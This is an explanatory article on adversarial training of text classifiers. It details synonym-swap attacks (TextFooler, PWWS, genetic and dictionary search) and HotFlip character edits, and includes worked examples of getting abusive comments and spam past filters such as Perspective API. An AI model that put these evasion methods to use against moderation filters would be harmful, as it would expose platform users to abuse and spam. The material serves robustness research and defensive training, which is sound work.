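# Adversarial training of text classifiers against synonym swaps and HotFlip character edits

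## Text classifiers and the errors an attacker wants

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, and websites use them to find abusive comments. Spammers and abusive commenters adapt by editing what they write, and often they only need to replace a telltale word with a synonym or change a single letter. One defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates edits of this kind, gives each edited text its correct label, and trains the classifier on the edited texts together with ordinary examples. Most of the theory comes from image recognition, although spam researchers had tried something close to adversarial training by 2005.

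### From text to a decision

A text classifier works on numbers, so it must first convert the text. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are whole words in some models and word fragments or single characters in others. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words with similar uses. A neural network then combines the embeddings into a score for each category, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. An abuse filter flags the text when the probability of "abusive" exceeds a threshold the operator chooses.

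A misspelling takes effect at tokenisation, the first step. A human reader easily recognises "idiiot" as "idiot", but a tokeniser with a whole-word vocabulary has no entry for the misspelling, and one that uses word fragments will probably split it into pieces that rarely occurred together in the training data. Either way, the network receives different numbers. Replacing "idiot" with "fool" is less disruptive because the model has an embedding for that word too, but it can still move the score across the threshold.

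### Two kinds of error

Take an imaginary abuse filter and 10,000 comments, of which 500 are abusive.

| | Flagged | Passed as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless comments | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |

The 50 abusive comments that passed are false negatives, so the false negative rate is 50 out of 500, or 10%. The 190 harmless comments that the filter flagged are false positives, so the false positive rate is 190 out of 9,500, or 2%. Overall accuracy is 97.6%, but a filter that never flagged anything would reach 95%.

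Real filters also miss more spam than their accuracy suggests. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) built a spam filter for text messages on DistilBERT, a compact language model. It classified 98.75% of 558 test messages correctly, with 2 false positives and 5 false negatives. Only 71 of the messages were spam, so the false negative rate was 7%.

An operator who lowers the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless comments, so a false negative rate means little without the false positive rate beside it. For this reason Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, held the false positive rate at 10% for every filter they compared. That rate is high, though they attributed part of it to users who had mislabelled messages. They also briefly tried 5% and found the resulting filters easier to attack. This makes sense because allowing fewer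 false positives means raising the threshold, so a spammer doesn't have to lower a message's score as far to get it through.

### What the attacker is after

An adversarial example is a text that someone has edited so that a classifier mislabels it, even though the correct label has not changed. If a commenter rewrites an insult as a compliment and a filter for insults lets it pass, the compliment is not an adversarial example, because the filter labeled it correctly.

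An attacker trying to get past a filter nearly always wants false negatives. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary can alter only malicious messages, gains when one of them passes as innocent, and is penalized for every change. The penalty represents the damage an edit does to the message, since a spammer has no use for an email that gets past the filter but no longer sells anything.

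Much of the later research uses film reviews instead, labelled "positive" or "negative", and counts an error in either direction as a success for the attack. It usually reports the attack success rate, which leaves out texts the classifier got wrong before the attack. Neither practice is unreasonable, but someone who runs a filter can't treat these figures as false negative rates.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's internal parameters, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one who also knows the training data, and calls attacks with partial knowledge "gray-box". Few spammers have a copy of the filter they want to beat, but its developer can use white-box attacks to look for the worst case before anyone else finds it.

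### Why text is not like an image

Researchers worked out most of the theory of adversarial examples on images, where an attacker can make changes as small as they like. Hummel and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, with each pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. When an attack could shift every pixel by up to 0.02, accuracy fell only from 98.63% to 97.58%. With shifts of up to 0.15, it fell to 32.47%.

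Language is discrete, so "any perturbation is perceptible", as *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) puts it. An image attacker can make changes that nobody will see, but a text attacker can at most preserve the meaning for the reader, and changing even one word can alter it. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a white-box method that uses the classifier's gradient to choose which character or word to change. It gives the example of "this was a good movie". Replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the sentiment, so a classifier that changes its answer in response is correct.

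Discreteness also makes the search for edits harder. The gradient shows which small change to the input would raise the classifier's error fastest, and an image attacker can follow it. A text attacker can't follow it directly because the space of texts is neither continuous nor convex, as Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*. A short step from the embedding of "good" lands on a vector that belongs to no word, and so does the midpoint between "good" and "great", so the attacker has to jump from one real word to another.

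Hummel and colleagues' results don't show that text classifiers are safer than image classifiers, because they tested the two differently. On the images they ran attacks that searched for damaging changes, but on the text they only applied a fixed list of mild edits: a few digits for letters ("netw0rk"), extra spaces, and a polite closing phrase. Their spam filter held up under these edits. None of the spam messages they show went from spam to legitimate, and the filter caught one message after the character changes that it had missed in its original form. Older work on spam filters shows what such a search can do to a text classifier.

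### Early attacks on filters

Most spam filters of the early 2000s were linear. A linear filter has a weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind, the weight depends on how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The weights don't depend on context, so a few words with strongly negative weights can offset the positive weights of an obvious sales pitch.

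Dalvi and colleagues attacked a naive Bayes spam filter in three ways, including an early form of synonym substitution. Their adversary could replace up to 20 words in an email with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and the attack counted every replacement equally, however well it suited the sentence. The test collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. With the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and 408 after it, so its false negative rate rose from about 20% to 85%.

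Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipated the attack. For each incoming message, it added up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the adversary would have disguised in that form. This filter missed 164 of the edited messages and wrongly flagged one legitimate message. The improvement was large, but the adversary had designed its edits to beat the old filter and didn't know about the new one. When both sides could keep adapting, in the version of the game where the adversary adds words, they never settled on fixed strategies. Innocent-looking words became suspicious once they were common in spam, so the adversary stopped using them, and they then became useful to it again.

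Their adversary also had complete knowledge of the original filter, an assumption that Lowd and Meek (2005) called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They asked what an attacker could do with only test messages. The attacker starts with one message that the filter passes and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second one word at a time. When the filter's decision changes, the attacker has two messages that differ by one word and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Adding any other word to the barely blocked message shows whether that word helps it pass. For linear filters that record only which words are present, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can use a manageable number of queries to find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

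Their experiments measured how many "good words" an attacker had to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam past filters trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. Against a naive Bayes filter, an attacker needed 112 words using only public word lists and no queries, or 29 words with about 62,000 queries. Against a maximum entropy filter, which is a form of logistic regression, 9 words were enough after about 69,000 queries. The maximum entropy filter had 31% fewer false negatives than naive Bayes on clean text (text that no attacker has edited), so accuracy on clean text was a poor guide to which filter would better resist attack.

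Lowd and Meek also tried retraining the filters on attacked messages, a precursor to adversarial training for text. Before retraining, the query-based attacks cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining, the filters blocked about as much attacked spam as the original filters had blocked without an attack. The paper doesn't describe a new search for good words against the retrained filters. Lowd and Meek assumed, and said they hoped, that developers could retrain faster than spammers could find new lists of good words.

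Interest moved from spam to abuse as websites began to moderate comments by machine. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (February 2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested a new Google service that scored comments for toxicity. With black-box access through the public demonstration page, they tried misspellings, dots and spaces until the score dropped. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" took one comment from 84% to 20%, and "st.upid" took another from 86% to 2%. All nine phrases they show started between 79% and 91% and fell to 20% or less. They picked those phrases by hand from the site's own examples, so the result shows that such edits exist but not how often they work on comments in general. Random misspellings worked less well, which fits the DistilBERT finding that edits work much better when someone has tested them against the classifier. The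 service also made the opposite error, still giving scores of 65% to 84% when they added "not" to the same insults, as in "you're not an idiot".

*Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which returns to the problem of negated insults, reports that the service had not significantly improved since then. Google updated the model from time to time without version numbers (Hartmann, 2026), so no one can now repeat the 2017 test on the 2017 model. The service will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

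### Training against the worst edit

Hosseini and colleagues considered adversarial training as a remedy and doubted that it was practical to train on all variants of every word. Later the same year Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out a formulation for images that does not require all variants, only the worst one for the classifier as it currently stands. Their version adds a small disturbance to the pixels. One can't add a disturbance to a word, so for text it is easier to use a set of allowed edits, as Ivgi and Berant do in their definition of robustness. The objective is then:

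$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

- $x$ is a text and $y$ is its correct label, such as "abusive".
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of labelled texts that the classifier has to deal with, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. In practice developers average over a training set.
- $S(x)$ is the set of allowed edits: every text that the attacker may turn $x$ into without changing its correct label, including $x$ itself.
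- $x'$ is one text from that set.
- $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $L$ is the loss, which is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. The usual choice is minus the logarithm of that probability.

The inner maximum in the formula is the largest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed edit. Suppose a comment is abusive and the classifier gives "abusive" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. If one allowed edit lowers the probability to 0.80 (loss 0.22) and another lowers it to 0.30 (loss 1.20), the inner maximum is 1.20. For the outer minimum, the developer adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average of these worst losses. Training alternates between finding the worst edits and adjusting $\theta$, since every adjustment may change which edit is worst.

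Mądry and colleagues stress that a solution would provide a guarantee. If the worst loss over $S(x)$ is small enough, no edit in $S(x)$ fools the classifier on that text, however the attacker searches for one. The guarantee doesn't cover edits outside the set. If the set includes an edit that changes the meaning, such as replacing "good" with "bad", training will teach the classifier a wrong answer.

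Adversarial training also depends on finding the change that maximizes the classifier's loss. For images, Mądry and colleagues restarted their gradient search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and kept reaching nearly the same loss, which is decent evidence that gradient search would not find a much higher one. There is no such assurance for text. A comment with 20 replaceable words and five synonyms for each has 6 to the power of 20 versions, or nearly four quadrillion. That is too many to check, so in practice training uses the worst edit its search finds, and an attacker with a better search may find a worse one.

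## Generating examples by swapping synonyms

Adversarial training needs far more edited texts that fool the classifier than anyone could write by hand, so developers generate them with a program. The program takes a text that the classifier gets right, replaces a word with a synonym and checks the new score. It repeats this until the classifier gives a wrong answer or there are no synonyms left to try.

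### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, present a software library that assembles attacks of this kind from four interchangeable parts:

- The goal function defines success, which for most published attacks on classifiers is any wrong label.
- The transformation proposes edits, for example every synonym of a given word.
- The constraints rule out some of those edits, such as any that put a verb in place of a noun.
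- The search method decides which edits to try, in what order, and which to keep.

The library includes 16 published attacks rebuilt from these parts. In one example, a sentiment classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When an attack called TextFooler replaces "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier rates the phrase as negative with 100% confidence.

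The transformation and the constraints determine the set of allowed edited texts, S(x) in the training objective. A looser set makes any attack look better because it contains more texts that might fool the classifier. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) complained that researchers who proposed a new search method often changed this set at the same time, so nobody could tell which change had raised the success rate.

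Attacks need a search method because there are too many versions to check in full. A text with W replaceable words and T synonyms for each has (T+1)^W versions. With eight synonyms per word instead of five, the earlier comment with 20 replaceable words would have 9^20 versions, or about 1.2 × 10^19. A classifier that scored a thousand texts a second would take nearly 400 million years to score them all.

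### Where the synonyms come from

One way to find synonyms is to look up the words with the closest embeddings. But ordinary embeddings often place opposites close together, because they occur in similar contexts. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" was "west". Swaps like these would often change the correct label along with the classifier's answer.

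Mrkšić and colleagues' remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing embeddings using dictionaries. It pushes known antonyms' vectors at least 90 degrees apart, pulls known synonyms together, and otherwise keeps each word near its old neighbours where possible. They used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, and the procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

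Counter-fitted embeddings still have only one vector per word, so a word gets the same neighbours in every sentence. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, give the example of a sentence about a woman who breaks a pie dish. An attack that used these embeddings generated "tart" and "cake" as substitutes for "pie", but also "apple" and "shoemaker". "Shoemaker" presumably appeared because a cobbler can be either a dessert or a person who mends shoes.

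WordNet, the database that Dalvi and colleagues used against spam filters in 2004, has fewer odd entries because people compiled it by hand. Its main fault is that it offers too few synonyms. It has none for "pie", and Zang and colleagues got an average of only about three substitutes per word from it. It also lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and the attack has no way of identifying the sense the writer meant. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) shows a WordNet swap that changes a reviewer's "funny" to "laughable", which is usually derogatory.

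Zang and colleagues preferred HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into about 2,000 basic units. They treated two words as interchangeable if the words had a sense with the same units, which gave 11 to 14 substitutes per word. For "pie" they got more than 60, including "cheese", "ham" and "popcorn", which are other foods rather than synonyms. Such a swap probably won't affect whether a film review is positive, but it would matter in a text about food.

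A masked language model is trained to fill in blanks, so it can suggest words that fit the context of a sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used the language model BERT in this way to attack classifiers built on BERT. It left the original word visible, because if "cat" were blanked out in "I like the cat", the model could just as well suggest "dog". The typical fault of this method is that a word can fit the sentence but change its meaning. The model doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment classifiers Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove antonyms. Words that aren't antonyms can also change the meaning. When Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, ran BAE, another attack that uses a masked language model, it changed a "powerful" piece of filmmaking to a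 "short" one.

### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which became a standard point of comparison. It is a black-box attack that needs the classifier's probabilities as well as its decisions. It works as follows:

1. Score the original text, then delete each word in turn and score what is left. The importance of word $w_i$ is the resulting drop in the probability of the correct category $Y$:

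$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

Here $X$ is the text, $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without the word $w_i$, and $F_Y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to $Y$. If deleting the word is enough to change the classifier's answer, TextFooler adds the rise in the probability of the new category.

2. Sort the words by importance and drop stop words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.
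3. For the most important word, collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (identical directions score 1).
4. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech. This would remove "afford" as a substitute for "expensive".
5. Put each remaining candidate into the text and discard it if the result differs too much from the original. To measure this, TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that converts a whole sentence into one vector, and compares the two vectors.
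6. Score the versions that are left. If any of them changes the classifier's answer, choose the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the swap that lowers the probability of the correct category most, if any does, and return to step 3 with the next word.

The search is greedy, so it takes the best swap available at each step and never reconsiders it. The filters in steps 4 and 5 are automatic and don't guarantee that the text keeps its meaning. The rule in step 5 is also ambiguous. The paper describes comparing each new version with the original text, but its pseudocode compares it with the version before the latest swap, which would let small changes add up.

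Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack a BERT classifier on IMDb film reviews. Changing 6.1% of the words reduced the classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack took an average of 1,134 queries per review on this dataset, where reviews averaged 215 words, and 166 on a collection of reviews of about 20 words.

In fake-news detection, Jin and colleagues' attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 97.8% to 19.3%. They found it easy to make real news look fake but much harder to make fake news look real, so the overall drop in accuracy overstates the risk of fake news getting past a filter.

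### A greedy attack on one sentence

Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "A charming film with a clever script and a wonderful cast" a 0.94 probability of being positive. The scores in this example are invented, as are the candidates that pass the filters.

| Step | Queries | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Score the original | 1 | 0.94 |
| Delete each of the 11 words in turn | 11 | without "wonderful" 0.70, "charming" 0.78, "clever" 0.85; little change for the rest |
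| Replace "wonderful" | 3 | "fantastic" 0.95, "marvellous" 0.91, "wondrous" 0.81 |
| Replace "charming" | 3 | "delightful" 0.80, "enchanting" 0.77, "cute" 0.58 |
| Replace "clever" | 3 | "smart" 0.55, "shrewd" 0.47, "crafty" 0.41 |

The attack keeps "wondrous" and then "cute". At the third word, both "shrewd" and "crafty" bring the probability below 0.5. The attack chooses "shrewd" if the encoder rates that sentence as closer to the original. The result is then "A cute film with a shrewd script and a wondrous cast", after 21 queries. If all six content words had three candidates each, there would be 4,096 versions to check.

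Ranking the words took more than half of the queries. Deletion requires one query per word, so ranking alone would take about 215 queries for an average-length IMDb review.

### PWWS and the order of the swaps

TextFooler started with "wonderful" because deleting it did the most damage, but none of its synonyms did much. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), the attack by Ren and colleagues, takes both into account. It first replaces each word with a placeholder for an unknown word, and the drop in the probability of the correct category is the word's saliency, $S_i$. It then tries every synonym of every word in the original text and records the largest drop that each word's synonyms can cause, $\Delta P_i^*$. The score that decides the order is:

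$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

The fraction, called a softmax, converts the saliencies into positive weights that sum to 1. PWWS sorts the words by $H_i$ and makes the chosen swaps in that order until the classifier's prediction changes.

In the invented example, suppose the placeholder has the same effect as deletion, so that "wonderful" has a saliency of 0.24 and "charming" has one of 0.16. The softmax is fairly flat for such small numbers, so "wonderful" gets only 8% more weight. Its best synonym lowers the probability by 0.13, while replacing "charming" with "cute" might lower it by 0.25, so PWWS would start with "charming". In practice, the order depends mostly on the probability drops. To determine this order, PWWS has to score every candidate before it makes the first swap. With three candidates for each of the six content words, that would take 30 queries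 here (1 for the original, 11 for the saliencies and 18 for the candidates).

Ren and colleagues tested the order of replacement separately on IMDb reviews, using a convolutional network. Replacing words by saliency alone cut the network's accuracy from 86.55% to 9.64% and changed 14.38% of the words. Going from left to right did nearly as well. PWWS cut accuracy to 5.50% and changed only 3.81% of the words, so its main advantage was needing far fewer changes.

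The original PWWS attack also replaces names, for example swapping one place name for another that is common in texts from other categories. TextAttack's version leaves this out because it would need the full dataset and the correct labels in advance. Results for "PWWS" may therefore come from either of two slightly different attacks.

### Genetic search

A greedy search can miss swaps that work only in combination. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm, which improves many versions of the text at once.

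The algorithm starts with 60 versions of the text, each with one randomly chosen word replaced. To pick the replacement, it takes up to eight close neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings, keeps the four that a language model scores highest in that context, and chooses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong category. If no version fools the classifier, the algorithm produces a new generation. The best version survives unchanged. Each of the other 59 is a "child" of two earlier versions, taking each word at random from one parent, and then has another word replaced. If one parent has "a cute film" and the other has "a wondrous cast", the child may get both. Versions that come closer to fooling the classifier are more likely to become parents. The search stops after 20 generations at most.

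The attack succeeded 97% of the time against a recurrent network trained on IMDb reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, it changed "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" to "horrific acting, horrific plot, and horrifying choice of actors". These swaps and a few milder ones later in the review moved the classifier from 78% confidence in "negative" to 60% confidence in "positive".

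Alzantot and colleagues compared their attack with a simpler one that made the same kind of replacements one after another and succeeded only 52% of the time. The simpler attack was a weak baseline, however, because it chose words at random instead of ranking them by importance.

### Ranking words by gradient

A developer who attacks their own classifier has access to its gradients and doesn't need to delete words one by one. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, calculate the importance of word $x_i$ as:

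$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

Here $e_i$ is the word's embedding and $L$ is the classifier's loss. Each entry of the gradient measures how much the loss changes when the matching entry of the embedding changes slightly, and the formula adds up the absolute values of these entries. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the importance of every word, however long the text is. For the 11-word sentence above, a single backward pass would replace the 11 deletions.

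Yoo and Qi attacked 1,000 IMDb reviews with TextFooler. The attack took 17,268 seconds when it ranked words by deletion and 8,760 seconds when it ranked them by gradient. Their own attack, A2T, which they designed for adversarial training, took 5,988 seconds. A2T also ranks words by gradient, but it checks sentence similarity with a smaller model.

The ranking is only approximate. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that the size of a gradient without its direction can't precisely predict the effect of a swap. A word may have a large gradient even though all its synonyms lie in directions that make the classifier more confident. Attackers without access to the model still have to remove or mask words to rank them. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a newer black-box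 attack that still starts by replacing each word with a placeholder.

### What the searches cost

The number of queries an attack needs matters to developers as well as attackers. At TextFooler's 1,134 queries per review, attacking each of the 25,000 IMDb training reviews once would take about 28 million queries.

To compare search methods fairly, Yoo and colleagues ran them all with the same transformations and constraints. These are their results for a BERT classifier on Yelp reviews, with synonyms from WordNet. The last column covers only texts on which every method succeeded.

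| Search method | Attack success rate | Queries per successful attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.9% | 118 | 11.2% |
| Ranking by gradient | 53.7% | 94 | 9.1% |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% |
| PWWS | 58.2% | 395 | 6.1% |
| Greedy search without ranking | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% |
| Beam search | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% |
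| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% |

Greedy search without ranking tries every synonym of every remaining word before each swap. Beam search does the same but keeps the eight best versions at each step instead of one. Particle swarm search, which Zang and colleagues brought to text attacks, also keeps a population of versions and moves each one towards the best ones found so far.

Ranking the words made little difference to the success rate here. It mattered more with HowNet, which offers more substitutes. Deletion ranking succeeded 91.9% of the time, gradient ranking 77.6% and random order 72.3%. Across all of Yoo and colleagues' tests, the genetic algorithm almost never beat beam search and usually needed more queries. They recommended ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search for texts of a sentence or two.

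The source of synonyms also affects how much computation an attack needs. One pass through a masked language model provides candidates for every position in the text, and the attack doesn't have to check each swap with a second model. Li and colleagues reported that BERT-ATTACK used 454 queries per IMDb review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler, and reduced accuracy slightly more.

### Dictionary attacks and evolutionary search since 2025

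An attacker who wants to disguise many texts can do most of the searching once, in advance. Lowd and Meek's attackers did this with lists of good words in 2005, and Enhos, Wein and Alfeld did it with synonym swaps in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (2025). They took 200 frequent words from IMDb reviews, attacked 100 reviews containing each word, and recorded which swaps changed the classifier's answer. They scored swaps higher for large drops in confidence and frequent success, and lower for changes in meaning. To attack a new review, their program applies the highest-scoring swaps until the answer changes or it has tried 30, then undoes any that were unnecessary. One effective swap for positive reviews was replacing "brilliant" with "brainy".

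This attack succeeded on 99.70% of IMDb reviews with an average of 27.49 queries. Among eight older attacks tested for comparison, the lowest average was 39.26, and particle swarm search needed more than 100,000. The 27.49 average excludes the queries used to build the dictionary and was measured after the method had refined its scores in 2,000 earlier attacks. A real attacker might prefer to build the dictionary on a different model, because sending many queries to the target could expose them. With a dictionary from a similar model and no earlier attacks to refine it, the average was 31.22 queries and the success rate 97.73%, so the method doesn't depend much on advance access to the target. However, Enhos and colleagues had trained the target on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made it easier to fool.

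Query counts from different papers aren't directly comparable. Enhos and colleagues report 106.73 queries for TextFooler, about a tenth of what Jin and colleagues measured. That is too few to delete each word once in an average-length IMDb review, so the two set-ups must have differed.

Singh and colleagues returned to genetic search in 2026 with an attack called GAversary. It also uses counter-fitted embeddings, but looks for replacements that fit the four words on either side, rather than neighbours of the original word. On one-sentence film reviews, it cut the accuracy of a convolutional network from 76.83% to 5.82% with about 92 queries per review. BAE left accuracy at 27.58% with 59 queries, and A2T left it at 44.28% with 16. Against BERT, GAversary cut accuracy from 84.24% to 19.51% with about 133 queries.

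It is hard to say how much of this success comes from the evolutionary search. GAversary has no constraints on part of speech or sentence similarity, while BAE and A2T have both, so this is the kind of unequal comparison that Yoo and colleagues had criticised. GAversary changed about 21% of the words in the convolutional network's reviews, compared with 13% or 14% for the other two, and some swaps were plainly wrong, such as "per" for "the". The low query count is also puzzling, because in Yoo and colleagues' tests a genetic algorithm with a population of 60 needed between 375 and 1,670 queries on short film reviews. The GAversary paper gives its population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another. The target models were also old. The strongest was BERT, from 2018, which TextFooler had already beaten.

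## Generating character edits with HotFlip

A synonym attack rarely has more than a few dozen candidates for each word, but single-character edits are far more numerous. A text of 200 characters, in an alphabet of 70 letters, digits and punctuation marks, has 200 × 69 = 13,800 versions that differ from it by one character. A black-box attacker would have to score all of them to be sure of finding the most damaging one. HotFlip, a white-box method introduced by Ebrahimi and colleagues in 2017, uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every such change from one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. Yoo and Qi's attack uses the gradient only to decide which word to replace, while HotFlip also uses it to choose the replacement.

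### From one-hot vectors to a flip

HotFlip's character attack works on classifiers that process text one character at a time. Such a classifier represents each character as a one-hot vector, with one entry for each symbol in the alphabet. The entry for that character is 1 and the rest are 0. If the alphabet were just d, e, i and k, the letter "i" would be (0, 0, 1, 0).

In practice, a program finds a character's embedding by looking up a row in a table, and a lookup has no gradient. But *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding text that activates particular parts of a language model, points out that multiplying the character's one-hot vector by the table gives the same row. Multiplication has a gradient, so the backward pass can calculate how steeply the loss rises or falls with each entry of each one-hot vector, including the entries that are currently 0. HotFlip uses these slopes to estimate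 the effect of replacing one character with another.

Suppose an attacker replaces the character $a$ at position $i$ with the character $b$, a change that Ebrahimi and colleagues call a flip. In the one-hot vector for that position, the entry for $a$ falls from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ rises from 0 to 1. The whole change is a vector with −1 in one place, +1 in another and zeros everywhere else:

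$$\vec{v}_{ib} = (\vec{0}, \dots, (0, \dots, -1, \dots, 1, \dots, 0)_i, \dots, \vec{0})$$

Adding this vector to the original text $x$ gives exactly the edited text. To estimate the new loss, HotFlip assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate all the way from $x$ to the edited text. The rate of change in the direction of the flip is the directional derivative:

$$J(x + \vec{v}_{ib}, y) - J(x, y) \;\approx\; \nabla_x J(x, y)^{\top} \vec{v}_{ib} \;=\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

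Here $J$ is the classifier's loss, because $L$ will soon stand for the length of the text. The zeros in the flip vector cancel every slope except two, those of the new character and the old one. HotFlip calculates this difference for every position and every possible new character, and chooses the flip with the largest:

$$\max_{i,\,b} \left[ \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} \right]$$

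Each possible replacement has its own slope, so the formula, unlike Yoo and Qi's ranking, uses the gradient's direction as well as its size.

### A case with three positions and four letters

In this example, an abuse filter receives the comment "die", and its alphabet contains only the letters d, e, i and k. The slopes in this table are invented.

| Position | Current letter | Slope for d | Slope for e | Slope for i | Slope for k | Estimated change in loss |
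|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | to e +0.2, to i −0.1, to k +0.1 |
| 2 | i | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.3 | to d +0.6, to e +0.5, to k +0.8 |
| 3 | e | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | to d +0.9, to i +0.4, to k +0.5 |

Changing the last letter to "d" gives the largest difference in slope, 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9. The steepest slope is 0.7, for an "e" in position 1, but the "d" already there has a slope of 0.5, so changing it would raise the loss by only about 0.2.

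That flip turns "die" into "did", so the text is no longer a threat. To avoid such changes of meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a flip only if the new string was not a word in the vocabulary. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou kept this rule when they extended HotFlip to translation in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018). Without it, a flip could turn the German "nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), and a system that then wrote "nude" would be translating correctly.

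With "did" ruled out, the best flip is "dke", which raises the loss by an estimated 0.8. If the filter originally gave "abusive" a probability of 0.82, the loss was 0.20. The estimated loss after the flip is then 1.00, which corresponds to a probability of 0.37. If the estimate is right, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would let the comment through.

### Insertions and deletions

HotFlip treats an insertion as a sequence of flips. The classifier reserves a fixed number of slots for each word and fills the unused ones with a blank symbol. To turn "past" into "pas!t", the attack flips the "t" to "!" and the blank after it to "t". Putting the "!" at the front of the word would take five flips, because every letter moves one slot right. A deletion moves letters to the left. "Actor" becomes "actr" when the "o" flips to "r" and the final "r" flips to a blank.

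The estimate for a chain is the sum of the differences for its flips. A long chain could score higher than a single flip just because it has more terms, so HotFlip divides the sum by the length of the change vector. A chain of $N$ flips has $N$ entries of −1 and $N$ entries of +1, so its length is $\sqrt{2N}$. Suppose an insertion needs two flips, with a total estimate of 1.0. Its score is 1.0 / √4 = 0.50. The single flip to "dke" scores 0.8 / √2 = 0.57, so it would rank higher. The correction may not matter much, since Ebrahimi and colleagues found in their translation work that it had little impact.

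### Beam search and its cost

One edit is often not enough. After each edit the text is different and so are the slopes, so HotFlip has to run the classifier again before choosing the next one. For their main attack, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search. It scores a version with $m$ edits by adding up the estimates for those edits:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \nabla_x J(x_{t-1}, y)^{\top} \vec{v}_t$$

Here $\vec{v}_t$ is the change vector for edit $t$, and $x_{t-1}$ is the text just before that edit. Each term is an estimate, so errors can build up along the sequence. In the translation work, Ebrahimi and colleagues got better results by replacing the sum of past estimates with the actual loss of the current text, which the search had already calculated, and adding an estimate only for the next edit.

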